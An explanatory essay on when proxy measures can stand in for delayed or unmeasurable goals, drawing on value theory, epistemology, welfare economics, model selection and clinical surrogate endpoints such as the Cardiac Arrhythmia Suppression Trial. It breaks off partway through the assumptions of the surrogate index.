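# When a proxy is justified: stand-in properties for goals that are delayed or cannot be measured

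## What makes a property a stand-in for a goal

A proxy is a property that people measure or pursue because it stands in for something else they want. Cancer researchers record whether a drug shrinks tumours, because finding out whether it lengthens lives can take years. Education ministries compare schools by test scores, though they hope pupils will do well as adults. Psychologists use a questionnaire to judge how severe a patient's depression is, because no instrument measures severity directly. In each case, the goal is the property people want for its own sake in the decision at hand, and they use a proxy because the goal cannot be observed in time to guide the decision or cannot be measured.

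Proxies can mislead, as when a drug shrinks tumours without helping anyone live longer, or a school raises its scores without changing its pupils' prospects. Statisticians, doctors, economists, lawyers and philosophers have rival accounts of when someone is right to rely on a proxy. AI researchers face the same question because they often train systems on a measurable reward in place of the behaviour they want. All of these accounts depend on a distinction between what people want for its own sake and what they want because of something else.

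### Final, instrumental and evidential value

Ask why it is good to help someone in need, and the answer might be that it is good for people's needs to be met. Ask why that is good, and the answer might be that it brings them pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) uses a chain of questions like this to argue that the explanation has to stop somewhere, at a thing that is good without borrowing its goodness from anything further along. That thing has final value: it is valuable for its own sake. (Many philosophers say "intrinsic value" instead. Others keep the terms apart, because some objects seem valuable for their own sake only on account of their history. One example that Dussault (2014), in *Fitting-Attitude Analyses and the Relation Between Final and Intrinsic Value*, discusses is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana.)

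Everything earlier in the chain derives its value from the final good, and the encyclopedia entry calls this derived value "parasitic" on the value at the end. If someone found a shorter route to the final good, the world would be no worse for losing the links it skipped.

The most familiar derived value is instrumental value, which a thing has because it helps bring about something else. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes a person who wants to inject their sister with penicillin. Suppose she has a 90 per cent chance of surviving pneumonia with the drug and a 30 per cent chance without it. If her survival counts as 1 and her death as 0, the expected value is 0.9 with the injection and 0.3 without it. The penicillin's entire value is the difference, 0.6. If the person came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, they would immediately stop wanting to give it, but would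 care about their sister as much as before.

A thing has evidential value when it is valuable because it indicates a goal, whether or not it also causes the goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a medical test to show that instrumental value is not the only derived kind, though philosophers often write as if it were. A good result is welcome because it indicates that the patient is healthy, but it does nothing to make the patient healthy. *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ* (Tenen 2022) gives the example of a miner who values a canary as a sign that carbon monoxide is at a safe level. According to Dussault, the philosopher Ben Bradley calls evidential value "signatory value" and adds another derived kind, contributive value, for things that matter as parts of a valuable whole.

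### Causes, parts and indicators

A proxy is a property that people look at or aim at because they can't look at or aim at the goal itself. A cause of the goal is not always used this way. A doctor prescribes a medicine because it causes recovery, but doesn't check the prescription to find out how the patient is doing. The same property can be both a cause and a proxy. High blood pressure helps cause strokes, and doctors also use it to judge who is likely to have one.

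Parts of a goal are harder to distinguish from proxies. In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz imagines waking up wanting to run two miles. He might want to run for his health, in which case the run is a means. But he might just want some aerobic exercise, and running two miles *is* getting exercise, so the run is part of the goal. Schmidtz suggests that we criticise a means by asking whether it really helps to secure the further end, and a part by asking whether it really constitutes that end. For a proxy, the question is how well it tracks the goal. Someone who has run the two miles has had the exercise, whereas someone who relies on a proxy always has to infer the goal from it. A part also becomes a proxy when someone uses it to judge the whole. Arithmetic is part of an education, but an arithmetic mark is a proxy when a parent uses it to judge everything else the school teaches.

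A thermometer reading is an indicator. It shows how warm a room is but doesn't affect the warmth. It becomes a proxy when someone uses it in place of the goal to make a decision. For example, a landlord who has promised to keep the tenants comfortable uses the reading as a proxy for comfort by checking only the thermometer. Whether a property is a proxy therefore depends on how someone uses it, and can't be determined by examining the thermometer alone.

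The landlord's case also shows why manipulating an indicator directly can be futile. Warm air raises the thermometer reading and makes the tenants comfortable, but the reading itself has no effect on their comfort. Holding a match under the bulb would raise the reading while the room stayed cold.

The same structure is much harder to see when the numbers come from records of people. Suppose that pupils whose parents read with them at home average 60 points on a test and later earn 30,000 euros a year, while other pupils average 50 points and earn 27,000. Suppose also that reading at home causes both gaps, and that the score itself has no effect on earnings. In the records, ten extra points go with 3,000 extra euros a year, so it is right to forecast higher earnings for the average pupil with 60 points than for the average pupil with 50. Now a school drills the second group in exam technique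 until they average 60 as well. A forecast based on the records would be a gain of 3,000 euros each, but the actual gain is zero because the drilling changed nothing that affects earnings. A score of 60 also becomes weaker evidence of higher earnings, since it no longer separates the two groups.

### When the goal is already known

The main test of whether a property is an end or a stand-in is whether it would still give someone a reason to prefer one option over another if they knew how each option would turn out for the goal. If it would not, they wanted the property only for the sake of the goal.

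Suppose school programme A raises test scores by 5 points but does not affect adult earnings, while programme B raises scores by 2 points and earnings by 900 euros a year. A ministry that sees only the scores will pick A. If it was using scores purely as a proxy for earnings, it will switch to B when it learns the earnings figures, because A's three-point lead in scores has no value to it in itself.

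A ministry that also values scores for their own sake may stay with A. If each point is worth *v* euros of yearly earnings to it, apart from the point's effect on earnings, then A is worth 5*v* and B is worth 2*v* + 900, so the ministry prefers A only if *v* is more than 300. If *v* were 100, it would choose B, as would the ministry that cares only about earnings, so the choice would not distinguish the two. A cleaner test holds the goal fixed by offering both ministries two programmes that each add 900 euros, one with a gain of 2 points and the other with a gain of 5. The ministry that values scores only as a proxy is indifferent, and the other chooses the 5-point gain.

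The decision model in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* makes it possible to put this more exactly. In that model utilities attach to outcomes, and everything else matters only by changing how probable the outcomes are. Write *g* for a value of the goal, *s* for the proxy and *a* for the option. For someone who uses *s* purely as a proxy, the worth of an option is

Σ U(*g*) × P(*g* | *s*, *a*), summed over the possible values of *g*.

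A chooser who uses a property *s* only as a proxy for a goal *g* uses it to estimate the probability of each value of *g*, and their utility does not depend on *s*. Once they know *g*, its actual value has probability 1, so *s* no longer affects the calculation. If they value the property itself, their utility is U(*g*, *s*), and *s* remains part of the calculation however much they learn.

The test works only if the chooser knows the whole of the goal. If the earnings figures cover only the first five years of work, scores may still help predict earnings over the next thirty, so a preference for higher scores would not be evidence that they have final value. Scores might also stand in for a second goal, such as whether people grow up able to follow a political argument. A ministry that still cares about scores after learning the earnings should therefore repeat the test with that goal known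 too. The test also identifies only ends. Penicillin no longer matters once the sister's recovery is certain, and neither does the two-mile run once the exercise is done, so distinguishing proxies from causes and parts requires a separate test.

Feelings are a poor substitute for the test. Tenen considers whether people value a thing for its own sake when they have emotions about it, or when they regard it as irreplaceable, and finds counterexamples to both ideas. A driver can be furious with a car that matters to them only as transport. A woman who has lost a ring from her partner's grandmother may think that nothing could replace it, though she values it only for her partner's sake. Tenen proposes instead that people value a thing for the sake of something else when they protect or seek it because they want it to contribute to that other thing. The test also depends on people's reasons,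 which they do not always know. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* recommends hypothetical dilemmas for finding out where a value comes from, but warns that the answers are error-prone.

An evaluator who mistakes a proxy for an end counts the same effect twice. JPT's *Asset Management*, written for petroleum engineers, gives the example of a pipeline. Preventing operating accidents matters because accidents kill people, damage the environment, and affect costs and revenue. An evaluation that scores all of those and then adds a separate score for accidents counts the same harm twice. In the school case, suppose that past records suggest 400 euros of yearly earnings per point, and that a cautious official adds this amount for each point to the known effects on earnings. Programme A then comes to 2,000 euros and programme B to 800 + 900 = 1,700. The official picks programme A, which does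 nothing for earnings, even though earnings were the only goal and the effects on them were already known.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people give proxies too much weight. In *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues, 1987), each participant judged pollution-control options twice, once given their cost and the amount of pollution-related illness, and once given their cost and the level of emissions, an indirect measure of illness. Expected utility theory implies that emissions should matter only as much as the illness they predict. Nearly all the participants gave emissions more weight than that, and the error was expensive in a simulated policy choice. The best-fitting explanation was that people set the weights by a general sense of how important pollution is compared with money, without working out how much of one they would trade for the other.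 The study covered only stated judgements about a single topic, so the size of the bias may differ in other decisions. *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* describes a two-step procedure that can help guard against this bias, in which the decision maker first predicts each objective from the available measures and then states preferences over the objectives alone.

### One property as both end and proxy

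A property can be valued both for itself and as a stand-in for something else. Schmidtz points out that a person can run for the sake of running and for their health on the same morning. Similarly, a parent may be glad that a child reads well both because reading well is good in itself and because it suggests how the child will manage later. The test then rightly gives a mixed answer, because learning the child's future would remove the second reason but leave the first.

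The role can also change with the decision. A summary of the decision-analysis book *Value-Focused Thinking* notes that an end in one decision may be a means in another. Earnings are the goal when the ministry compares programmes A and B, but a graduate deciding how to live may treat them as a rough stand-in for well-being. Schmidtz separates the reasons for adopting an end from the reasons for later pursuing it, and suggests that a person might cultivate a love of writing to help their career and still want to write after retiring. A proxy can become an end in the same way. Philosophers disagree about whether some properties, including knowledge, satisfied preferences and the simplicity of theories, are goals or stand-ins.

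### Three obstacles and three uses

Sometimes the goal is only delayed. Pupils' earnings at forty can't be measured yet, but researchers can check whether scores predicted earnings for pupils who left school decades ago. In other cases the goal can be observed but is too expensive to measure in full. A city could examine every resident for illness caused by pollution, but it measures emissions because that is cheaper. It can still check the proxy by paying to examine a sample of residents. Shoppers face a small version of this problem. In *The Construction of Preferences for Crux and Sentinel Product Attributes*, MacDonald, Gonzalez and Papalambros describe important product attributes that are difficult for people to assess, and easier ones that people associate with them. Shoppers can act on this association merely because they perceive it, but that doesn't justify using the easier attribute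 as a stand-in.

When a goal cannot be observed, researchers cannot check a stand-in against it directly. *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* lists depression severity, reading comprehension and socioeconomic status among the concepts that social scientists cannot measure directly and must approach through more accessible ones, much as physicists measured temperature through volume. Researchers can compare a depression questionnaire only with other indicators, since the true severity is not available for comparison.

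How people use a proxy matters as much as what prevents them from measuring the goal directly. They use proxies to estimate, to choose and to reward, and each of these uses requires a more robust connection to the goal than the one before.

A ministry that wants to forecast what this year's school leavers will earn is estimating. It needs scores to correlate with earnings among similar pupils, but it doesn't need to know why they do. The records of the pupils whose parents read with them supported a sound forecast even though the scores didn't cause the earnings.

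Choosing between programmes requires stronger evidence, because the ministry needs to know how earnings change when a programme changes scores. An association between scores and earnings among pupils who were in no programme cannot establish this, as the example of the drilled pupils shows. Choosing is easier in one respect, because the ministry can misjudge the size of both effects and still pick the better programme if the scores rank the two correctly, but they do not rank A and B correctly.

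When the ministry starts to pay teachers by their pupils' scores, it leaves them to decide how to raise those scores, and they know far more than the ministry does about the easy ways to do it. The connection between scores and earnings now has to hold for methods that the ministry never compared, including some that teachers adopt because they raise scores quickly. A measure tends to become less reliable when people use it as a target, which is known as Goodhart's law.

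## Knowledge, satisfied preferences and simplicity: ends or stand-ins?

In Plato's *Meno*, a lucky guess about where the town of Larissa lies will get a traveller there as well as knowledge will. Most people think it is better to know than to guess correctly, but philosophers disagree about what knowledge adds. If people want knowledge only because it usually brings true beliefs, it is a proxy, and it should add nothing to a belief that is already true. A similar dispute concerns whether satisfying people's preferences makes them better off or only tends to go along with their being better off. Philosophers of science also disagree about why anyone should prefer a simple theory.

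### Knowledge and the swamping argument

Reliabilists think that knowledge is true belief that comes from a reliable process, meaning one that usually produces true beliefs. (Most of them add a clause to exclude certain lucky cases.) Goldman and Olsson (2009), in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, set out the best-known objection to this theory, the swamping argument:

1. Knowledge is true belief that a reliable process produced.
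2. If a belief is true, it is no more valuable for having come from a reliable process.
3. So knowledge is no more valuable than a true belief from an unreliable process.

The argument is named for the idea that the value of truth "swamps" the value of reliability. Since the conclusion seems wrong, most critics take the argument as a reason to reject reliabilism.

Premise 2 is that a proxy has no value left once the goal is held fixed, as in the ministry's choice between school programmes. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends it with an analogy. A reliable coffee machine is good because it makes good espresso, but a good espresso is no better for having come from a reliable machine.

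Goldman and Olsson point out that the analogy works only if taste is all that matters in a cup of coffee. Premise 2 likewise depends on what they call veritism, the view that all that matters in inquiry is getting true beliefs. Anyone who accepts veritism, reliabilist or not, therefore has to explain why justification, or any other addition to true belief, is worth having. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge*, the first wave of recent work concentrated on whether reliabilists had a special difficulty. Kvanvig, in *The Swamping Problem Redux*, traces the problem to the fact that values aren't always additive, and argues that it also affects accounts of knowledge as a marker of dependable sources.

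Goldman and Olsson show that a property can add value to another even when it gets its own value from that other property. A thousand dollars plus a lottery ticket with a 10 per cent chance of another thousand is worth more than a thousand dollars alone, even though the ticket matters only because of the money it might bring. By contrast, a bank certificate for a lump of gold adds nothing to the value of the gold, because it concerns gold the owner already has. So reliability could still add value to a true belief if it made some further good more likely.

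Goldman and Olsson reply that someone with knowledge is more likely to form true beliefs in future than someone whose belief is merely true. They imagine a driver who meets two forks on the way to Larissa and depends on a navigation system. Suppose that a reliable system is right at 90 per cent of forks and an unreliable one at 50 per cent, and that either system happens to be right at the first fork. The driver then has a 90 per cent chance of a true belief at the second fork with the reliable system, but only a 50 per cent chance with the unreliable one. On the reliabilist's definition, the driver had knowledge at the first fork only if the system was the reliable one, which is also the case with the better chance of a true belief at the second.

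The reply depends on four empirical conditions: the same kind of problem comes up again, the method is available when it does, the person uses it again, and a method that works in one situation works in similar ones. Olsson, Tjøstheim and colleagues later returned to these conditions in *The Cognitive Basis of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Value Problem for Reliabilism*. The conditions don't always hold. Goldman and Olsson describe a person who learns a skill, uses it to reach one true belief, and immediately loses it to a stroke. They count that belief as knowledge, but it leads to no others. They answer that everyday generalisations tolerate exceptions, just as money is valuable even though some rich people are killed for theirs. But the reply can't explain why knowledge is *always* better than mere true belief, which is what Wayne Riggs and Kvanvig want explained.

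A more serious problem appears when the reliable system is wrong at the first fork, as it will be one time in ten. The driver then has a false belief and no knowledge, but if she keeps using the system, her chance of being right at the second fork is still 90 per cent. The chance is the same for a driver who guessed correctly at the first fork and only then switched on a reliable system. Both drivers' prospects are better because they have a reliable system, and knowledge at the first fork is at most a sign of having one. The reply therefore shows that knowledge has value as evidence, which someone who cares only about true beliefs can accept, but not that knowledge is an end.

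Goldman and Olsson's other reply is that people have come to value reliable ways of forming beliefs independently of the results. They start by observing that people value whole types of thing for their usual effects. Having money usually leads to things people enjoy, so they value having it even when a particular banknote never gets spent. Goldman and Olsson admit that this isn't enough. Taking aspirin is a valuable type of action, but having a headache relieved by aspirin is no better than having it go away by itself. They therefore add "value autonomization", in which something that people first valued as a means comes to have value of its own. In their example, people may originally have valued the desire to help others because it leads to helpful acts, but many now think that a helpful act done from a good motive is better than the same act done from a bad one.

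This reply works only if reliable thinking is more like a good motive than like an aspirin. Goldman and Olsson acknowledge that value autonomization has no rigorous empirical support. Even if people value reliability in this way, they could be mistaken, like the participants in the 1987 pollution study who gave too much weight to emissions. Goldman and Olsson respond that philosophers' evidence about value comes from intuitions, which may not match objective facts about value, so the psychology behind those intuitions matters. This is a fair defence of their method, but explaining why people treat knowledge as an end doesn't show whether they are right to do so.

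Someone who thinks knowledge is an end can reject veritism instead. Ernest Sosa compares a person who knows to an archer who hits the target through skill rather than a lucky gust of wind. He thinks it is reasonable to want, for its own sake, to reach the truth through one's own performance. If someone could reach the same true belief by skill or by luck, with no further consequences, then on Sosa's view they have a reason to put some effort into the skilful route, while on the veritist's view they have none. Goldman and Olsson doubt that skill explains everything that separates knowledge from true belief, because two people can reason equally well from equally good evidence and one can still be right only by coincidence. This is a good objection to skill as a complete account of knowledge, but it doesn't show that skilful success is worth no more than lucky success.

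### Satisfied preferences and welfare

Cost-benefit analysis compares policies by what people would be willing to pay for the results. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, point out that this is supposed to promote welfare because willingness to pay indicates what people prefer, and the satisfaction of their preferences measures how well off they are. The second link is doubtful because people sometimes want what is worse for them due to false beliefs. For example, someone might pay 30 euros for a water filter because they wrongly believe the tap water is unsafe. People also want things for reasons unrelated to their own welfare. Hausman and McPherson conclude that welfare is not preference satisfaction.

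They still think economists can use preferences as evidence of welfare. On their evidential account, preferences are a good indication of what benefits people when those people know the relevant facts, judge their own interests competently, and choose for their own benefit. *Why Satisfy Preferences?* (Hausman 2012) argues that when these conditions fail, there is little reason to satisfy preferences. One attraction of the account is that economists can use it without first deciding what welfare consists of, much as people could use thermometers before they had a theory of heat.

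The rival view is that being well off consists of getting what one wants. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* supports a version based on informed preferences. The water filter is no objection to that version, since the buyer wouldn't want it if they knew the water was safe. Both sides can therefore agree that giving people free filters would do them no good.

The two accounts differ when people are well informed but are not thinking of themselves. Suppose a city is deciding whether to protect a distant wetland. Each of its 1,000 residents understands the scheme, will never visit the place, and would pay 20 euros purely for the sake of the birds. The scheme costs 15,000 euros, or 15 euros each. A cost-benefit analyst counts 20,000 euros of benefits and reports a net gain of 5,000. If the satisfaction of informed preferences constitutes welfare, the analyst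 is right, and every resident is better off by the equivalent of 5 euros. On the evidential account, the 20 euros show how much the residents care about the birds, but are not evidence that the residents themselves get any benefit in return for the 15 euros they each pay. The city may still have a good reason to protect the wetland other than the residents' welfare.

Defenders of the rival view can avoid this result by counting only preferences about a person's own life. Both sides would then leave out the 20 euros, but they would still disagree about whether an informed, self-interested person can want the wrong thing. Suppose a retired man with all the relevant facts chooses to live alone, and his health and mood steadily worsen. Someone who treats his preference as evidence can weigh it against these signs and conclude that living alone is bad for him. Someone who thinks informed preferences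 constitute welfare has to say either that living alone is good for him or that his preference wasn't fully informed. If they always say that it wasn't informed, it is hard to see what "informed" means apart from "good for him".

Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that the evidential account needs more work to show that self-interested preferences are reliable evidence of well-being. This is difficult because the account is neutral about what well-being is. To show that preferences track well-being, an economist needs something to compare them with, but health, mood and income are each evidence of well-being only on some views of what it is, and a neutral economist can't simply pick one. If well-being just is the satisfaction of informed preferences, no such comparison is needed, although economists would still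 have to work out what people would want if they were informed.

### Simplicity as a stand-in

A curve with enough bends can pass through every point on a graph, but scientists often choose a smoother curve that misses some of them. Sober (2002), in *What is the Problem of Simplicity?*, argues that there may be no single reason for this. Sometimes the simpler hypothesis makes the observations more probable, sometimes it was more probable to begin with, and sometimes it is less likely to fit noise in the data. On this view, simplicity is a proxy for different things in different problems.

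Sober gives the example of two students, Al and Beth, who look out of a seminar-room window at a lake. Each comes to believe that there is a sailboat with a red sail on the water. They might have been looking at the same object or at two different ones, and the hypothesis of a single object is the simpler one. Suppose that each student has a 0.9 chance of forming the belief when looking at such a boat and a 0.05 chance when looking at anything else, and that any given object has a 0.2 chance of being such a boat. Then the probability that both form the belief is

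- 0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.164 if they looked at the same object
- (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05)² = 0.048 if they looked at different objects.

The simpler hypothesis makes the matching beliefs about 3.4 times as probable because the students' beliefs respond to what is on the lake. If Al were equally likely to form the belief whatever he looked at, both hypotheses would make the matching beliefs equally probable, even though the first would still be simpler. The simpler hypothesis can also be improbable before the beliefs are considered. If the students pick objects at random and there are ten on the lake, the odds are 9 to 1 against their picking the same one, and a factor of 3.4 isn't enough to overcome that. It is enough with four objects, when the odds are only 3 to 1 against. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science similarly says of common causes in general that when it is reasonable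 to prefer a single cause, the justification usually depends on empirical assumptions.

When scientists fit models to data, simplicity helps to protect them from over-fitting, which means treating noise as part of the pattern. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike devised a score that takes account of this:

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of adjustable parameters, and *L* is the probability the model assigns to the data when its parameters take their best-fitting values. Lower scores are better. Suppose that model A has 2 parameters and ln *L* = −100, while model B has 6 parameters and ln *L* = −97. A scores 4 + 200 = 204 and B scores 12 + 194 = 206, so a scientist who goes by AIC chooses A. B fits the data better, but its four extra parameters raise ln *L* by only 3, and B would have the lower score only if they raised it by more than 4.

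An example from *The Material Theory of Induction* helps to explain the penalty. A random sample of 100 people contains 57 women, though the population is exactly half female. A statistician would estimate the proportion from this sample as 57 per cent. This estimate fits the sample better than the true proportion does, with ln *L* higher by 0.98. But a new sample will contain 50 women on average, and its ln *L* will be lower for the estimate than for the true proportion by an average of 0.99. Averaged over all possible first samples, the gain and the loss are each about one half. Estimating one parameter therefore makes ln *L* about 1 too high as a guide to new data, and estimating *k* parameters makes it about *k* too high. Subtracting *k* from ln *L* corrects for this, and multiplying the result by −2 gives AIC.

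*The Material Theory of Induction* says that the theorem behind AIC assumes that the true process is one of the possibilities the model contains, and that the sample is large enough for the central limit theorem to apply. The new data must also come from the same process as the old. The theorem does not assume that the world is simple. If the truth lies outside the model, *k* may be the wrong correction. Even if all the assumptions hold, the correction is only right on average, so a difference of 2 between A and B doesn't guarantee that A will predict better. In *Sober as a Judge*, Belot (2016) raises worries about using the large-sample behaviour of methods like AIC to show that simplicity is relevant to what we should believe.

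The right penalty for complexity depends on what simplicity stands in for. Sober compares AIC with the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which replaces 2*k* with *k* ln *n*, where *n* is the number of observations. AIC estimates how well a model's best-fitting member will predict new data, while BIC estimates how well the model's members fit the existing data on average. With 100 observations, A has a BIC of 209.2 and B has 221.6, so A does better on both scores. If B's ln *L* were −95, B would have a better AIC than A (202 against 204) but still a worse BIC (217.6 against 209.2). *The Material Theory of Induction* describes AIC as a method for finding the true distribution, and points out that prediction isn't always the aim. Archaeologists who want to know whether the bone fragments at a site came from one source or two may have no more fragments to predict.

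A scientist can also make a model simpler without improving its predictions. Suppose they fix B's six parameters at their best-fitting values and present the result as a new model with nothing left to adjust. It has *k* = 0 and ln *L* = −97, so its AIC is 194, well below A's 204, yet it will predict exactly as well as B. *Simplicity and the sub-family problem for model selection* argues that balancing fit against simplicity is a good guide only among models that scientists have some reason to consider independently of the current data. A low parameter count does not protect against over-fitting if someone used the data to choose which parameters to remove.

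If simplicity is a proxy for accurate prediction, evidence about prediction can count against it. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova et al., 2025) reconsiders the preference for simple models because very complex ones have succeeded in areas such as protein folding and climate forecasting, and because using more parameters than data points can have surprising benefits. Such results wouldn't trouble someone who valued simplicity for its own sake, which Sober mentions as a possibility if nobody can justify the preference in terms of anything else. That person would have some reason to choose the simpler of two models even if they already knew that both would predict equally well.

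Richard Swinburne claims that simplicity is evidence for truth, and that this is "an ultimate a priori epistemic principle" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity*). Simplicity is still a proxy on this view, since someone who knew which theory was true would have no further use for it, but Swinburne doesn't think it needs support from facts about the problem at hand. This matters when two theories predict exactly the same observations. Sober argues that the reasons for preferring the simpler of two theories with different predictions don't carry over to this case. Swinburne would still consider the simpler theory more likely to be true, other things being equal.

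Probability theory creates a difficulty for Swinburne. A straight line, *y* = *a* + *bx*, is a special case of the curve *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*², with *c* = 0. Whenever some straight line is true, so is some curve of this form, so the straight-line hypothesis can't be more probable than the curve hypothesis. Swinburne could compare the straight line only with curves for which *c* is not zero, but then he must say that *c* is more likely to be exactly zero than to have any other value. Sober, who raises this difficulty for an earlier proposal by Harold Jeffreys, compares favouring zero to expecting a sharp dart to land exactly at the start of a mile-long line. Swinburne could answer that laws of nature aren't like randomly thrown darts, but if his principle is ultimate, he can't offer a deeper reason for favouring zero.

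Kevin Kelly thinks that a preference for simple theories helps scientists find the truth even though simplicity is not a sign of it. Kelly (2004) compares the preference to directions that first send a driver away from her destination to reach the freeway, which can still be good advice. Suppose physicists want to know how many kinds of particle exist, and have found two. One team says "two" until a third turns up, so it would change its mind once if a third kind appeared. Another team says "three" from the start. If no third kind appears, this team must eventually switch to "two", because otherwise it would never reach the truth if there are only two. A third kind might then appear, and the team would have to change its mind a second time.

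Kelly (2007), in *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity*, proves a general result of this kind. It compares methods by how many false answers they give on the way to the truth, how often they change their answer and how late the changes come. A method does best in the worst case if and only if it always picks the simplest theory compatible with experience and keeps it while it remains the simplest. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, argue that the other defences of simplicity fail to explain how it helps us find true theories unless they already assume that the truth is simple.

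On Kelly's account, preferring simple theories has instrumental value because it minimizes how often scientists change their minds before they reach the correct theory, but a theory's simplicity is no evidence that it is true. Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, objects that this account gives scientists no reason to be confident in what their chosen theories imply about the world. An engineer who designs a bridge today needs the current theory of materials to be roughly right about the loads the bridge will carry. It doesn't help her much to know that physicists will reach the correct theory with as few changes of mind as possible.

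## The view that a proxy must carry the whole effect on the goal

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, in which the heart contracts before it has had time to fill. By the 1980s doctors knew that survivors with frequent extra beats had a higher risk of sudden death. The link had a plausible mechanism, since extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping blood. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats. Doctors could tell from a heart recording whether a drug was suppressing them in a particular patient, but they would need a long trial to find out whether it was preventing deaths.

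### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored a trial to test whether suppressing extra heartbeats would improve survival. Patients qualified if they had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Investigators first looked for a drug that suppressed each patient's extra beats, choosing from encainide, flecainide and moricizine. By 30 March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 patients and had suppressed the extra beats of 1,727, or 75 per cent. Only those 1,727 entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. This design favoured the drugs, because it excluded patients whose extra beats the drugs had failed to suppress.

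The results surprised the trial's safety monitoring board, according to the editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) states that after an average of 10 months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7 per cent), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0 per cent). This is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. Doctors had expected the drugs to prevent fatal arrhythmias, but 33 of the patients taking them had died of an arrhythmia or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped the trial of both drugs. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The investigators could not explain how the drugs had caused the extra deaths.

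According to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, philosophers usually take this case to show that statistical evidence is better than evidence about mechanisms. One of them, Holman, rejects that reading and sees the case as an example of massive bias from industry sponsorship. But doctors also had statistical evidence that extra heartbeats were associated with sudden death. They lacked evidence that using *these drugs* to reduce the extra beats would also reduce the deaths.

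Correlation with the goal is therefore not enough to justify using a proxy to choose treatments. On the strictest view, the proxy must carry the treatment's whole effect on the goal, so that the treatment cannot help or harm people in any way that the proxy does not reflect.

### Prentice's criterion

The statistician Ross Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed what he called "a rather restrictive criterion" for surrogate endpoints, the outcomes that trials use in place of how patients feel, function or survive. A test of whether the treatment affects the proxy should also be a valid test of whether it affects the goal. The main requirement for this is the surrogacy assumption: once someone knows the proxy, the treatment tells them nothing more about the goal. If *g* is the goal, *s* the proxy and *t* the treatment, then

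P(*g* | *s*, *t*) = P(*g* | *s*).

To see why this helps, consider how likely each outcome is under a given treatment:

P(*g* | *t*) = Σ P(*g* | *s*, *t*) × P(*s* | *t*) = Σ P(*g* | *s*) × P(*s* | *t*), summed over the possible values of *s*.

The surrogacy assumption justifies the second step. After that step, the treatment appears only in P(*s* | *t*), its effect on the proxy. If a drug leaves the proxy unchanged, P(*s* | *t*) is the same with or without the drug, so P(*g* | *t*) is too. A drug that changes survival must therefore also change the proxy.

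The reverse doesn't always hold, because a change in the proxy can leave the goal unchanged. If the proxy has only two values, such as "suppressed" and "not suppressed", and they carry different risks, any change in the proxy does change the goal. With more values, the changes can cancel out. Suppose the risk of death is 4 per cent for patients with low blood pressure, 2 per cent for those with normal pressure and 6 per cent for those with high pressure. Among 100 patients, 60 have normal pressure and 40 have high pressure, so the expected number of deaths is 1.2 + 2.4 = 3.6. A drug then gives low blood pressure to 10 patients from each group. The expected number of deaths is still 0.8 + 1.0 + 1.8 = 3.6. Molenberghs (2002) notes that the conditions Prentice gave for checking a proxy match his definition only when the endpoints have two values, and that they are hard to verify.

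Extra heartbeats fail the criterion for encainide and flecainide. If they had met it, patients whose extra beats were suppressed by the drugs would have died at the same rate as untreated patients with equally few extra beats. Since patients with few extra beats die less often than patients with many, fewer patients should have died on the drugs than on placebo. Instead, the death rate on the drugs was two and a half times the rate on placebo.

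Whether the assumption holds depends on the proxy, the treatment and the patients. The failure of these two drugs doesn't show that every way of suppressing extra beats is dangerous, or that the drugs are dangerous for everyone. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have often applied the trial's findings to patients with other heart conditions, for whom the trial provided no direct evidence.

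### The surrogate index

Prentice's criterion is about whether a treatment has any effect, but a ministry or hospital usually also needs to know how large the effect is. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) uses the surrogacy assumption to estimate the size of the effect from two datasets, neither of which would be enough alone.

Suppose a ministry wants to know how smaller classes affect adult earnings. It has test scores from an experiment that put some pupils in small classes and others in ordinary ones, but those pupils are too young to have earnings. It also has records of older people's school test scores and earnings, but not of their class sizes. Both sets of data may include facts that class size couldn't have affected, such as parents' income.

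The ministry uses the older records to build a prediction function, μ(*s*, *x*), which gives the average earnings of people with test scores *s* and background *x*. This is the surrogate index. It then calculates the index for every pupil in the experiment and compares the averages:

estimated effect = average μ in small classes − average μ in ordinary classes.

In the simplest version, the index gives each proxy a fixed weight. If pupils in the older records earned 200 euros more a year for each extra point in maths and 100 euros more for each extra point in reading, those amounts are the weights. If small classes raise maths by 4 points and reading by 3, the estimated effect is 4 × 200 + 3 × 100 = 1,100 euros a year. Because the weights come from the earnings each score predicts, the ministry doesn't have to decide how much a point in maths matters compared with a point in reading.

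The estimate is right on average if three assumptions hold:

1. *Unconfounded treatment.* Among pupils with the same background, those in small classes don't differ systematically from the others in ways that affect their scores or earnings. Assigning pupils at random ensures this.
2. *Surrogacy.* Among pupils in the experiment with the same scores and background, class size gives no further information about earnings.
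3. *Comparability.* Pupils in the experiment will have the same pattern of earnings as older people with the same scores and background.

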